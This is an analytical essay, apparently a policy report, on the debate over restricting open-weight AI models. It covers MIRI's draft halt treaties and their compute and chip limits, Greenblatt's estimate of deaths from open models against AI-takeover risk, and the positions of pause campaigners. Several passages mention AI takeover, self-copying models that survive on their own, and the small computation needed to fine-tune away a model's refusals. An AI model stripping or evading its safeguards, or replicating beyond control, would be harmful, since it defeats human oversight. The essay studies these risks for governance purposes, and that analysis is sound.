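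Legislation is also slow compared with the time by which open models lag behind closed ones. MIRI feared that regulators would always be trying to catch up. The AI Kill Switch Act, though fairly short, was still in committee four months after its introduction, which is as long as Epoch AI's average estimate of the lag. If lawmakers begin only when a closed model shows a dangerous ability, an open model may have it before they vote. An international agreement would probably take even longer.

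No one can count on a clear warning before a dangerous model is released. Petropoulos and colleagues, who favour tiered access, write that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse, and that this could turn the public against openness altogether. The risk of such a backlash gives supporters of open weights their own reason to want modest rules early.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research rejects the argument from precedent. In a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, he writes that acting on it would draw campaigners into big fights over a demand they may not fully believe in, for a doubtful and fairly small gain. He also thinks that large companies and governments will probably not want to publish the most dangerous models. That expectation is less reassuring now that a single company like Moonshot can publish a near-frontier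 model against the wishes of officials in other countries.

An opponent who privately thinks current models are harmless but refuses to say so for tactical reasons is also misleading the public. MIRI avoided this in 2024 by stating its view of current models and asking for the precedent anyway.

### Waiting for a first disaster

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues for waiting. He thinks the 9/11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident all show that the public hates preparing for a threat but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something has happened. In his view, people who call for restrictions in advance use up their political influence and lose, so they should call for them early only where waiting for the first harm would be too late.

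He thinks hacking clearly fails this test. Criminals may use open models to do billions of dollars in damage, but the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Or defenders with good models may prevent the damage, and then no ban would be needed.

Bioterrorism worries him more, but he takes comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, in which the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. He also argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. That might mean two deaths from anthrax letters instead of one, and he expects two deaths to be enough for the government to panic and ban everything.

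The objection Alexander finds strongest is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no attempts between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If AI-assisted attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts one year, there is a 61% chance of no attempt during it. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance of no attempt falls to 14%. He adds that hacking alone should get the public's attention in time.

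People may also fail to recognise a small attack as a warning. An anthrax letter that kills two people looks much like one that kills a single person. If the attacker used a downloaded model, investigators might never find out unless they recovered his computer.

A bigger difficulty is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the attacker's model in circulation. Alexander's plan could still work if the rest of the thousandfold increase required new and better weights, but the ban would come too late if new methods could produce it with the old ones. He assumes that new weights would be needed when he says in a footnote that people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". PostTrainBench is some evidence that new methods could be enough, though only in small models.

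Mowshowitz partly agrees with Alexander about the order of events. If the change is not too sudden, he writes on thezvi, smaller disasters from deliberate misuse will probably come before people fully lose control of AI. But he expects no serious response until something catastrophic happens or people get hurt, and he thinks the reaction to the Hugging Face attack confirms this. The attack led to bills in Congress, but no federal restriction on open weights has followed. That outcome fits Alexander's theory only if the public reacts only after deaths or very large losses, in which case his first warning would do more harm than an anthrax letter.

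### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt had quantified the choice a year earlier, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models that did give amateurs such help.

He estimated about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than in a world where only closed, well-protected models had this ability. The figure is very uncertain and comes mainly from a small chance of disaster. He thought open models with this ability would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. He put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points would account for 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest must come from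 a somewhat larger increase or from the possibility of much worse pandemics, which he also had in mind.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He thought publishing such models would do more harm than good if only these effects were considered.

Yet he concluded that publication was probably better, because he feared a much larger catastrophe. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let outside researchers fine-tune models freely and study their internals. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits would reduce the larger risk enough to outweigh the deaths.

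Publication would not have to reduce the risk of takeover by much. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a reduction of one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. No study could measure such a small effect. The effect could also go the other way, since, as Greenblatt acknowledges, open weights help outsiders make AI more capable. If publication increased the risk by one part in 16,000, it would double the deaths expected from publication instead of cancelling them. His conclusion therefore rests on a judgement about whether open weights help safety research more than they speed up dangerous development.

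One reader disputed this judgement, saying that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the large ones private. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also wrote that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which MIRI wanted the government to support.

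Greenblatt does not campaign for publication, which he calls paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thinks it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to release such a model without an impartial outside decision. But he advises people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against it either, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would take a lot of resources. He would prefer that they hold companies to their own safety policies and push for data filtering and better screening of DNA orders. He guessed that filtering or unlearning might cut the risk from open models to a half or a third.

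He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or can copy themselves and survive on their own. Late-2026 models may be approaching that point. On PostTrainBench, the open model GLM-5.2 did a small part of AI research, but the result doesn't measure how much faster the whole field would move.

### The cost of warning early

People who warn too early may be ignored later. Mowshowitz concedes that the level of ability at which open models become unsafe "has proven higher than I expected". The admission is to his credit, but he doesn't say what level he had expected or what he thinks it is now, so readers can't tell how large his mistake was or whether his next warning deserves more trust.

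MIRI's 2024 forecasts have a mixed record, and its clearest error was to underestimate how quickly open models would catch up with closed ones. It noted that an open model had taken nearly two years to match GPT-3.5, and suggested that open models might therefore match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has since shrunk to months. MIRI also expected near-future models to need the next level of protection in Anthropic's safety policy, and about 14 months later Anthropic applied that level to Opus 4 as a precaution. Capabilities have therefore advanced at least as fast as MIRI expected, but the catastrophes that opponents fear have not occurred.

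The higher the probability a warning gave, the more the lack of a catastrophe should count against it. Suppose someone gave each of five releases a 90% chance of causing a disaster, and none did. If the releases were independent, that forecast implied a one in 100,000 chance of no disasters, and the forecaster should lose all credibility. Someone who said 10% each time would have implied a 59% chance of no disasters and could reasonably repeat the warning. Greenblatt's estimate of the added risk, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, is lower still, so a few years without a disaster are very little evidence against it.

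One reader of Greenblatt's post thought some people should call these releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they would have credibility if things went wrong. This works only if their warnings are specific enough to be proven wrong. Almost no outcome could disprove Mowshowitz's general claim that open frontier models are unsafe, because he can always raise the capability level at which it applies. A warning that gives a specific capability, date and probability would be riskier to make, but would earn more credibility if it came true.

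## MIRI's proposed halt and what it would do to open weights

Nobody can yet say how capable an open model has to be before it is dangerous. MIRI therefore wants governments to halt the training of more capable general AI, open and closed alike, well short of any plausible danger level, until researchers know how to make it safe. MIRI has published two draft treaties for such a halt. Neither has an article on publishing weights, but both would cut off the supply of new near-frontier models by making it illegal to train them. They would do much less about weights people have already downloaded.

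### Four scenarios

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a research agenda called *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, from April 2026, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and probably use them to halt frontier development.
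- US National Project: the United States races to build superintelligence first and guards its models and methods.
- Light-Touch: governments leave most decisions to the AI companies, much as they did in April 2026.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries sabotage one another's AI projects, or threaten to.

MIRI considers only the Off Switch and Halt scenario acceptable. Open weights matter mostly in the Light-Touch scenario, where MIRI expects people to have open use of very powerful models. It says this would "dramatically increase the risk of misuse by bad actors", and it doubts that defences could keep up with biological weapons. But its main objection to Light-Touch is that nothing in it protects against loss of control. MIRI also rejects a US National Project, which would guard its weights closely, because the project would race to build systems nobody can steer and would raise the risk of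 war. Keeping weights private while continuing development would therefore not resolve MIRI's objections.

MIRI treats the off switch and the halt as separate steps because it thinks governments could agree to build the switch before they agree to use it. The switch could stop a company, a data centre or a supply of chips, but it would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limitation.

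*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), published two months after the agenda, says governments might need the power to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training. It also lists limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities as a key function of a halt. It argues that once dangerous systems exist, governments would have to focus on inference, and limits on training would matter less.

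Publishing a model's weights makes inference much harder to restrict, since a government would have to supervise everyone with enough chips to run the model, instead of one company and perhaps a few cloud providers. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, partly because they think controls on inference would be more invasive.

### Who would decide

MIRI's first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a revised version, which they call an agreement. Both drafts set the same training limits but put different people in charge.

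The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all countries. Five of the 15 seats on its executive council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority. In the November agreement, the council would start with only the United States and China, and could act only when both agree. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster.

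The difference would matter to anyone developing a new open model. Suppose a university in India wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and publish it. This is far below the limit in both drafts but large enough to require a report. Under the book's draft, the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. Under the November agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts.

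Inspectors must check that the run uses only approved techniques, and the technical body may refuse a run if it gets too little access to the training data. But the text does not limit refusals to these grounds, so either government could block a foreign open model to protect its own companies. India could complain to the executive council, but the council would consist of the same two governments.

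The two governments could also amend the agreement together without the other members' consent. They could add a ban on publishing weights, or allow larger open models if both found that useful. In the book's draft, an objection from any member state would block such an amendment.

### Limits on training and chips

The November agreement sets three thresholds for the computation used in training. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each one under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

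| Threshold | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need a report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No larger post-training run | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No larger training run of any kind | 2 years |

Some well-known open models exceed the top limit of 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit at a level where they don't expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and left some room for better methods. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They describe many of the draft's numbers as their best guess.

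The limit would be very tight for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion weights at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each of those weights per token of text, so a model of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about a third as much text for their far smaller *Deep Ignorance* models. A developer who wanted to stay under the limit would do better to train a smaller model on more text.

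Since computation is easy to hide in software, the agreement also controls hardware. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares that capacity to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

A short calculation shows how the chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the agreement uses as its standard. In a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, 16 of them running at full speed would perform

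16 × 989 × 10^12 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would then take two years, or four years if the chips ran at half their top speed. Scher and colleagues also estimate two years, because they assume half speed but use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rate. Repeating R1's training would take about eight years at their rate. A small operator could break the rule in theory, but the resulting model would be badly out of date.

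### Why the halt also covers research

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a model takes C FLOP to train today, one of equal ability would fit under the limit after

ln(C / 10^24) / ln 3

years. For R1, C is 4 × 10^24, so the answer is 1.26 years, or about 15 months. For gpt-oss-120B it is about 18 months. If the trend has held since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, a developer could now train its equal with about half the computation that the agreement allows.

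The chip limit would weaken in the same way. To give the same protection, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Governments would therefore have to monitor home computers within about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

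They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would bring both R1 and gpt-oss-120B under the limit at once.

The agreement would therefore restrict research into much better training methods for general AI, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips or ways to make them. Members would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

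The restrictions could be useful without stopping all progress. If they reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to a hypothetical 30%, a model like R1 would take about five years to fit under the limit instead of 15 months. But published research is as permanent as published weights, and no treaty could remove the papers in TrainExplorer's library from everyone's computers.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a broader research ban than the November agreement, and it could affect ordinary users of open models. The ban covers training methods designed for consumer hardware, and changes to frontier methods that make AI more efficient to use. Read literally, this could include ways to compress a large model to fit on a small machine, or to fine-tune one on a single graphics card. The November agreement leaves out this wording and covers only work that would substantially advance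 AI towards superintelligence or help people avoid monitoring. However, its commentary says that research into consumer hardware for training might need restricting later.

### Verification and enforcement

Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Inspectors could then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not determine. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

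To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and protect people who report violations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. That reasoning holds for inventing new training methods, but far more people can modify an existing open model. By their count, Hugging Face had eight million users in April 2025, too many for any government to interview, though most are surely harmless.

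The chip limit is also in the range where clusters are hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A hidden cluster of 100 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months at the rate assumed above, and could easily run or fine-tune most published models.

The agreement provides first for diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, it permits cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities being used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that have not joined. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters.

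The agreement's definition of an attempt to build superintelligence could bring open models into this system, because it covers any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation. A company that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to post-train a downloaded model would be presumed to be making such an attempt, even if it only wanted a better programming assistant. A strike over one such run is very unlikely, because the agreement requires force to be necessary and proportionate.

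### Weights that are already public

In a note on the training limits, Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They write that because developers have released many of these openly, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications, so they set a separate, lower limit on post-training. The book's draft contains the same note.

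The rules are fairly clear that anyone could run such a model on hardware up to the chip limit without telling the authorities. Larger facilities could also keep running old models under supervision, so a hosting company could go on selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The November agreement would nonetheless make the largest open models harder to run privately, although this effect isn't stated in the text. Besides limiting the speed of an unmonitored cluster, it limits the cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent secret training across many small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would just fit within the limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed it, needing 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per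 weight. Its users would have to compress it further, keep part of it in slower ordinary memory, or use a monitored facility.

The technical body could make this side effect much stronger. Scher and colleagues say it might have to lower the chip limit to eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A one-terabyte model would then no longer fit. The body's director could impose the change immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve it. This is the closest the agreement comes to recalling an open model, but it would work only on people who obey the rule or get caught, and it would not affect smaller models.

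The proposed agreement would also regulate fine-tuning, counting any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need approval, and larger runs would be illegal.

These limits would not prevent the fine-tuning that worries biosecurity researchers, because it takes little computation. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used two chips for 17 hours, which is at most about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly an eightieth of the amount that requires approval. The same attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 15 times as many weights at a time as the model in that paper, would still take less than a fifth of the amount that requires approval. Removing a model's refusals usually takes less computation than these attacks.

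The limits would not stop all the later methods that bring out latent capabilities either. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning Llama-3-405B on the 1,000 reasoning examples of the s1 dataset would also take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming each example was 10,000 tokens long and the model read them all five times.

Larger improvements would be illegal. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its earlier model V3. Scher and colleagues put total training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. These figures are too rounded to give the exact difference, but if the extra training used even a fifth of the apparent gap, it used twice what the agreement would allow.

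Open weights would offer a way around this limit, because the articles do not specify whether successive runs on the same weights count together. Twenty groups could take turns training one model, each using just under 10^22 FLOP and publishing the result for the next group. The model would end up with almost twice the permitted post-training, and no group would have had to report anything. A final treaty could close the gap by counting all the training a model has ever had. Inspectors would then need to trace the history of every altered copy, which would be difficult with thousands of them online.

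Honest users might be unable to do fine-tuning that the halt would permit. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune a very large model would need a monitored facility, because the hardware it could legally run itself would be too small. Inspectors could order such facilities to use slow connections between chips, which allow inference but make training impractical.

### New releases under a halt

Neither draft clearly forbids publishing a model. A developer could train one with less than 10^22 FLOP and release it without asking permission. For a larger run, the technical body could demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also test the finished model, but mainly to decide whether the thresholds need changing. The November agreement does not explicitly empower the body to keep a finished model private.

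The research rules could still block some releases. To run a model, users need to know its architecture, the way its calculations fit together. If the architecture were itself a prohibited advance, publishing the model would also publish the prohibited research. This problem would not arise for approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which could use only techniques on an official list.

New open models would therefore be much weaker than the best old ones for a long time. Kimi K3.1 Pro might remain the best open model for years, unless its users found good ways to improve it within the post-training limit.

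They might also get better models from the closed companies. The agreement restricts new training, but a company could keep a frontier model it had already trained, and nothing in the articles clearly stops it from publishing the weights. If a halt left a company with no new models to sell, it might release an old one for publicity, or sell it to someone who would release it. Its government could forbid this under national law, but MIRI's drafts do not require that. This is a serious gap for a hard-line opponent of open release, because the closed models are more capable.

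Old closed models could also become public through leaks. Scher and colleagues want better security for AI projects, and the technical body would coordinate security at monitored facilities. But MIRI is prepared for a halt of several decades, and even a small yearly risk would add up over that time. If ten frontier models each had an independent 1% chance of leaking per year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak in 20 years would be about 87%.

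The agreement would also leave much of the biological risk in place. It encourages narrow AI for purposes such as drug discovery, and the technical body could let a medical model exceed the normal training limit, so specialised models that help to design viruses might remain legal. Inspectors could look for dangerous material in the training data of larger runs, but the limits on biological data that some researchers want would still require a separate rule. A halt would do much more to address MIRI's fear of superintelligence than the fear of a pandemic made with existing tools.

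### Weak points in the design

Scher and colleagues assumed that the models existing when a halt begins are safe enough to keep using. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They did not know how hard monitoring inference would be if that changed, and said it might become impossible.

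Open models have since become better at parts of AI research. TrainExplorer showed that GLM-5.2 can choose and test training strategies for small models. This is far from automating the whole field, but the assumption is weaker than it was in 2025.

*The Closing Window* shows how demanding the alternative would be. It classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause large-scale harm, if it could automate enough AI research to produce such a model, or if someone could modify it to do either. According to the paper, once a developer has trained a model like this, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for theft of the weights. Both measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. If the developer had already published the weights, monitoring its inference would miss most users, and watching for theft would be pointless.

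Old models can also become more capable without any training. The agreement does not restrict better prompts or software built around a model, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at something important. Intology's Locus system got much better performance from Claude Opus 5 in roughly this way. The technical body is supposed to watch for such improvements. But if it found that an open model had become dangerous, its main response would be to tighten the limits on training, which would not affect the existing weights. It could also lower the chip limit, though this has the weaknesses described above.

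Other problems are secret projects and countries that refuse to join or decide to leave. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a warning, since it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. Near-frontier open weights would give a secret AI project a starting point and let it skip training a large model from scratch, the most conspicuous part of the work.

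Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that technical progress could change this. They estimated that efficiency improves threefold each year, so 10^24 FLOP would now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 at the time. A government that wanted the original level of caution would have to lower the limit to about 3 × 10^23, but it could not make a similar correction for the open models released since.

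### Political will

The largest obstacle to a halt is that the governments it depends on don't want one. Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make them act. MIRI adds in its 2026 summary that many policies gain support suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could prompt quick action.

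That has happened with other policies, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because it is equally consistent with a long period of inaction and a sudden change. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was arguably the kind of near miss MIRI had in mind, but no government responded with anything like a halt. A worse incident might have a larger effect.

MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the full agreement at once. In its example of a gradual path, the United States and China first start tracking their chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They then tell each other about large training runs. They negotiate binding limits only after that, while also testing ways to check each other's compliance. The confidential reports they would exchange along the way explicitly exclude model weights.

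Delay is especially harmful with open weights, because any weights developers publish before the limits take effect stay available afterwards. If governments needed two years to agree and open models stayed four months behind closed ones, the halt would begin with public models about as capable as the best closed models will be 20 months from now. Developers who saw the deadline coming might also publish early. If any of those models could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty based on limiting training would have come too late.

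Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take today, including working with China on standards for open weights and for testing whether models help people make biological and similar weapons. These standards would not require a halt or a register of the world's chips, and they come close to what Amodei asks for. They would also apply before publication, when a developer can still withhold the weights. A hard-line opponent would consider them far too weak, since a developer could still publish any model that passed, and MIRI doubts that today's tests can show a model is safe.

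## Pause and stop campaigns on open release

MIRI's proposed halt needs governments that want one, and several campaign groups that share MIRI's fear of superintelligence are trying to persuade them through protests, lobbying and open letters. Stop AI asks for a ban on open weights. PauseAI and ControlAI have published proposals that don't mention open weights, though parts of them would make open release harder.

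### What each group asks for

Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is smarter and more economically productive than any one human in every field. Its undated proposal, apparently from early 2025, includes a demand to "Ban the open-source proliferation of large AI models". The demand is a single line in a list of current harms that also covers AI-generated pictures and mass surveillance. That line doesn't define "large" or give an argument for the ban.

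Stop AI's main demand would affect open weights far more. The group wants governments to make AI companies destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Taken literally, this would include Kimi K3.1 Pro and its main open rivals. A company can delete its own copies, but Stop AI doesn't explain how anyone would find and destroy copies that other people have downloaded.

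PauseAI wants a treaty rather than a permanent ban. Its October 2024 proposal would require an international agency to approve large training runs and the deployment of finished models (PauseAI, 2024). Developers could deploy a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities, and PauseAI says tests alone can't establish this. Neither this version nor the February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025) mentions weights. If publishing weights counts as deployment, PauseAI is asking for a strict version of the tests Amodei wants. But PauseAI doesn't define deployment, so although its proposal shows that it opposes training more powerful models, it leaves unclear whether it opposes publishing the weights of existing ones.

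PauseAI recognises that old models can become more capable. As a long-term policy, it suggests limiting the publication of new training algorithms and of improvements in how models run, some of which "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". Other opponents use this concern about latent capabilities as an argument against publishing weights. PauseAI would restrict the new methods instead, although a published method is as hard to recall as a published model.

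Two other parts of the proposal could affect open models. PauseAI wants developers to be liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. A company could reduce this risk by monitoring the users of a hosted model, but it could not monitor people who run published weights themselves. PauseAI also suggests that training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion weights, should need the agency's approval. If "training runs" includes fine-tuning, a hospital would need international approval to adapt even a small downloaded model. MIRI's draft agreement would let the hospital do this without approval if it used less than 10^22 FLOP. PauseAI probably doesn't intend to be stricter than MIRI here, since it says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal.

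In the same FAQ, PauseAI says it doesn't think current models are an existential threat. This resembles MIRI's 2024 concession, but PauseAI was answering a question about GPT-4, so the statement may not apply to the models of late 2026. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and the global group's documents don't establish the US group's position on weights.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, prefers licensing. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the White House in March 2025, recommends a US regulator that would license large training runs, large data centres and applications built on licensed models. The response doesn't mention open weights, but it would require applicants for a training licence to submit a plan for managing the model, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. Developers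 can't promise to shut down copies that other people hold, so a strict regulator might refuse to license an open model.

The data-centre licence would do less to restrict the use of open models. It would apply above 10^17 operations a second, the top speed of about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model, fit in the memory of about 35 H100s at one byte per weight. A company could therefore run the model on its own machines without this licence, though it might still need a separate licence for its application.

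ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* also asks for a ban on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use these capabilities. This requirement suits a hosted model, which one company runs for everyone. With a downloaded model, each user would presumably have to demonstrate this themselves, and few would know how.

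ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years and includes a rule against AIs that improve other AIs. In an online discussion, the plan's creators explained that this rule covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation instead of human programming. A reader replied that this definition covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It also covers every open-weight model, because training is a form of optimisation. Someone who used the open model GLM-5.2 to train a smaller one, as the TrainExplorer researchers did, would apparently break the rule. However, the rule would restrict only how people use the weights, so someone could still publish them.

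The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, started the public campaign for a pause with an open letter in March 2023. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the letter inspired PauseAI's name and that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the letter called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4 and did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. Because the letter was about training, it does not show what the institute now thinks about publishing weights.

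### Where the thresholds fall

The groups' limits on training computation also differ in how many open models they would affect:

| Proposal | Training computation | Rule above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI, first step | 10^25 FLOP | Ban the model and destroy it |
| Stop AI, later limit | 10^12 FLOP | Phase the system out |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Train only if safety can be guaranteed |
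| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Obtain a licence |
| MIRI's agreement of November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Do not train |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B exceed MIRI's limit but not the three limits of 10^25. Stop AI and PauseAI would also judge models by their capabilities, so they might still restrict these two models. PauseAI's third criterion is a size of more than a trillion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost three trillion.

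Stop AI's later limit of 10^12 FLOP seems to rest on a mistake. The group compares it with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but a computer's power is measured in operations per second, while a training limit counts total operations. A single H100 GPU can perform 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the limit would outlaw practically every useful neural network, including the specialised tools that Stop AI says it wants to allow.

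### Present harms and future ones

Critics say that campaigners confuse the harms AI does now with those it might do later. In one online debate about a pause, a critic argued that stopping the training of more powerful models would not address harms from existing ones. The critic thought this confusion was especially damaging to the debate over open-source AI, because it makes the dangers of future systems seem like reasons to oppose current ones.

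A defender of the campaigns replied that present harms and larger risks have a common solution. If governments fully enforced laws against present harms, the defender argued, companies could not develop or deploy frontier models the way they do now. The defender said that people already use open models for harms such as copying authors' work and generating images of child sexual abuse, and that stopping these would protect people today and keep larger risks from building up.

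This reply is persuasive for some measures. PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted material, and it says openly that the ban would both help authors and slow progress towards superintelligence. Developers train frontier models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, so the ban could plausibly do both.

The risk of fake sexual images of real people is a weak argument for Stop AI's proposed ban on publishing large language models. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues found that open image models add to this risk. But those models are far smaller than the leading language models, and many are already public, so the ban would leave them in use. Stop AI therefore needs a separate argument, based on what large models can do or will soon be able to do. Biosecurity researchers and MIRI have each made one, but Stop AI uses neither.

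PauseAI mostly avoids the confusion by saying plainly that it fears future systems.

### Protests and letters

In the best-known protest against open release, demonstrators gathered at Meta in 2023 to object to what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of its models. Stop AI cites only the protest's website for its own demand. The protest had no visible effect on Meta's releases. The following year, the company published the weights of Llama-3-405B, which is much larger than Llama 2.

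The campaign groups' later protests have mostly had other targets. In July 2025, Stop AI (2025) announced a protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco against the attempt to build AGI. A list of pages PauseAI had published by early 2026 includes protests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, at international summits, and in Amsterdam, to urge the Dutch government and the chip-equipment maker ASML to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. None of the page titles mentions open weights, though one page is about keeping dangerous capabilities from "appearing or spreading".

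These targets make sense for groups that want to stop training, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models and ASML's machines help make the chips. A campaign against open release in 2026 would have to target Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all in China. Stop AI plans to focus on the United States first and on China and Russia later.

An unusual campaign against open release came from the Christian Action Network, an American group outside the AI safety movement that says it defends "faith, family, and freedom". Its president, Martin Mawyer, sent subscribers an email on 23 December 2025 titled *Open-Source AGI Fantasy Is Ending. Meta Just Proved It*. In it he attacked Mark Zuckerberg's promise that Meta would openly release its most powerful systems once they reached superintelligence. Mawyer argued that nobody can recall a published model, that its harm would spread worldwide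 at once, that misuse is certain, and that nobody would be legally responsible. He said his group had also drafted example liability rules for such releases.

Mawyer's first point is the same as MIRI's. His claim that misuse is certain is plausible for minor crimes, since a published model may have many users, but it doesn't follow that someone will certainly cause a catastrophe. He also uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, so he says little about models near the frontier but short of superintelligence.

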